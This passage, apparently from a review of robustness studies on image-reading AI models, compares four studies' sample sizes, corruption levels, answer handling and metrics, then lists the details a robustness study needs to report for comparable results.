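| Cheng and colleagues | 600 scans, plus fundus photographs | weak artefacts, still interpretable | three versions | wrong | relative drop |
| Liu and colleagues | about 4,300 questions | difficult but possible to read | one letter only | wrong, unless the rule finds a letter | absolute drop |
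| Cui and colleagues | 500 samples | SSIM of 0.50 to 0.59 | not described | not described | absolute drop |
| Imam and colleagues | ten image datasets | level 5 of a preset scale | one text per label | cannot occur | mCE |

No two rows match in more than one column. For its results to be comparable with others, a robustness study would have to state:

- the exact model version, the test date, the full prompt and any limit on the length of replies
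- the number of patients, original images and degraded copies
- the code and strength of each corruption, and whether it comes before or after resizing
- the correct, wrong and missing answers on clean images and at each severity level
- the accuracy from guessing and from the question without its image
- how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with a confidence interval from paired data
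- for attacks, the access, the budget and its scale, the steps or queries, and the share of originally correct answers that the attack overturned
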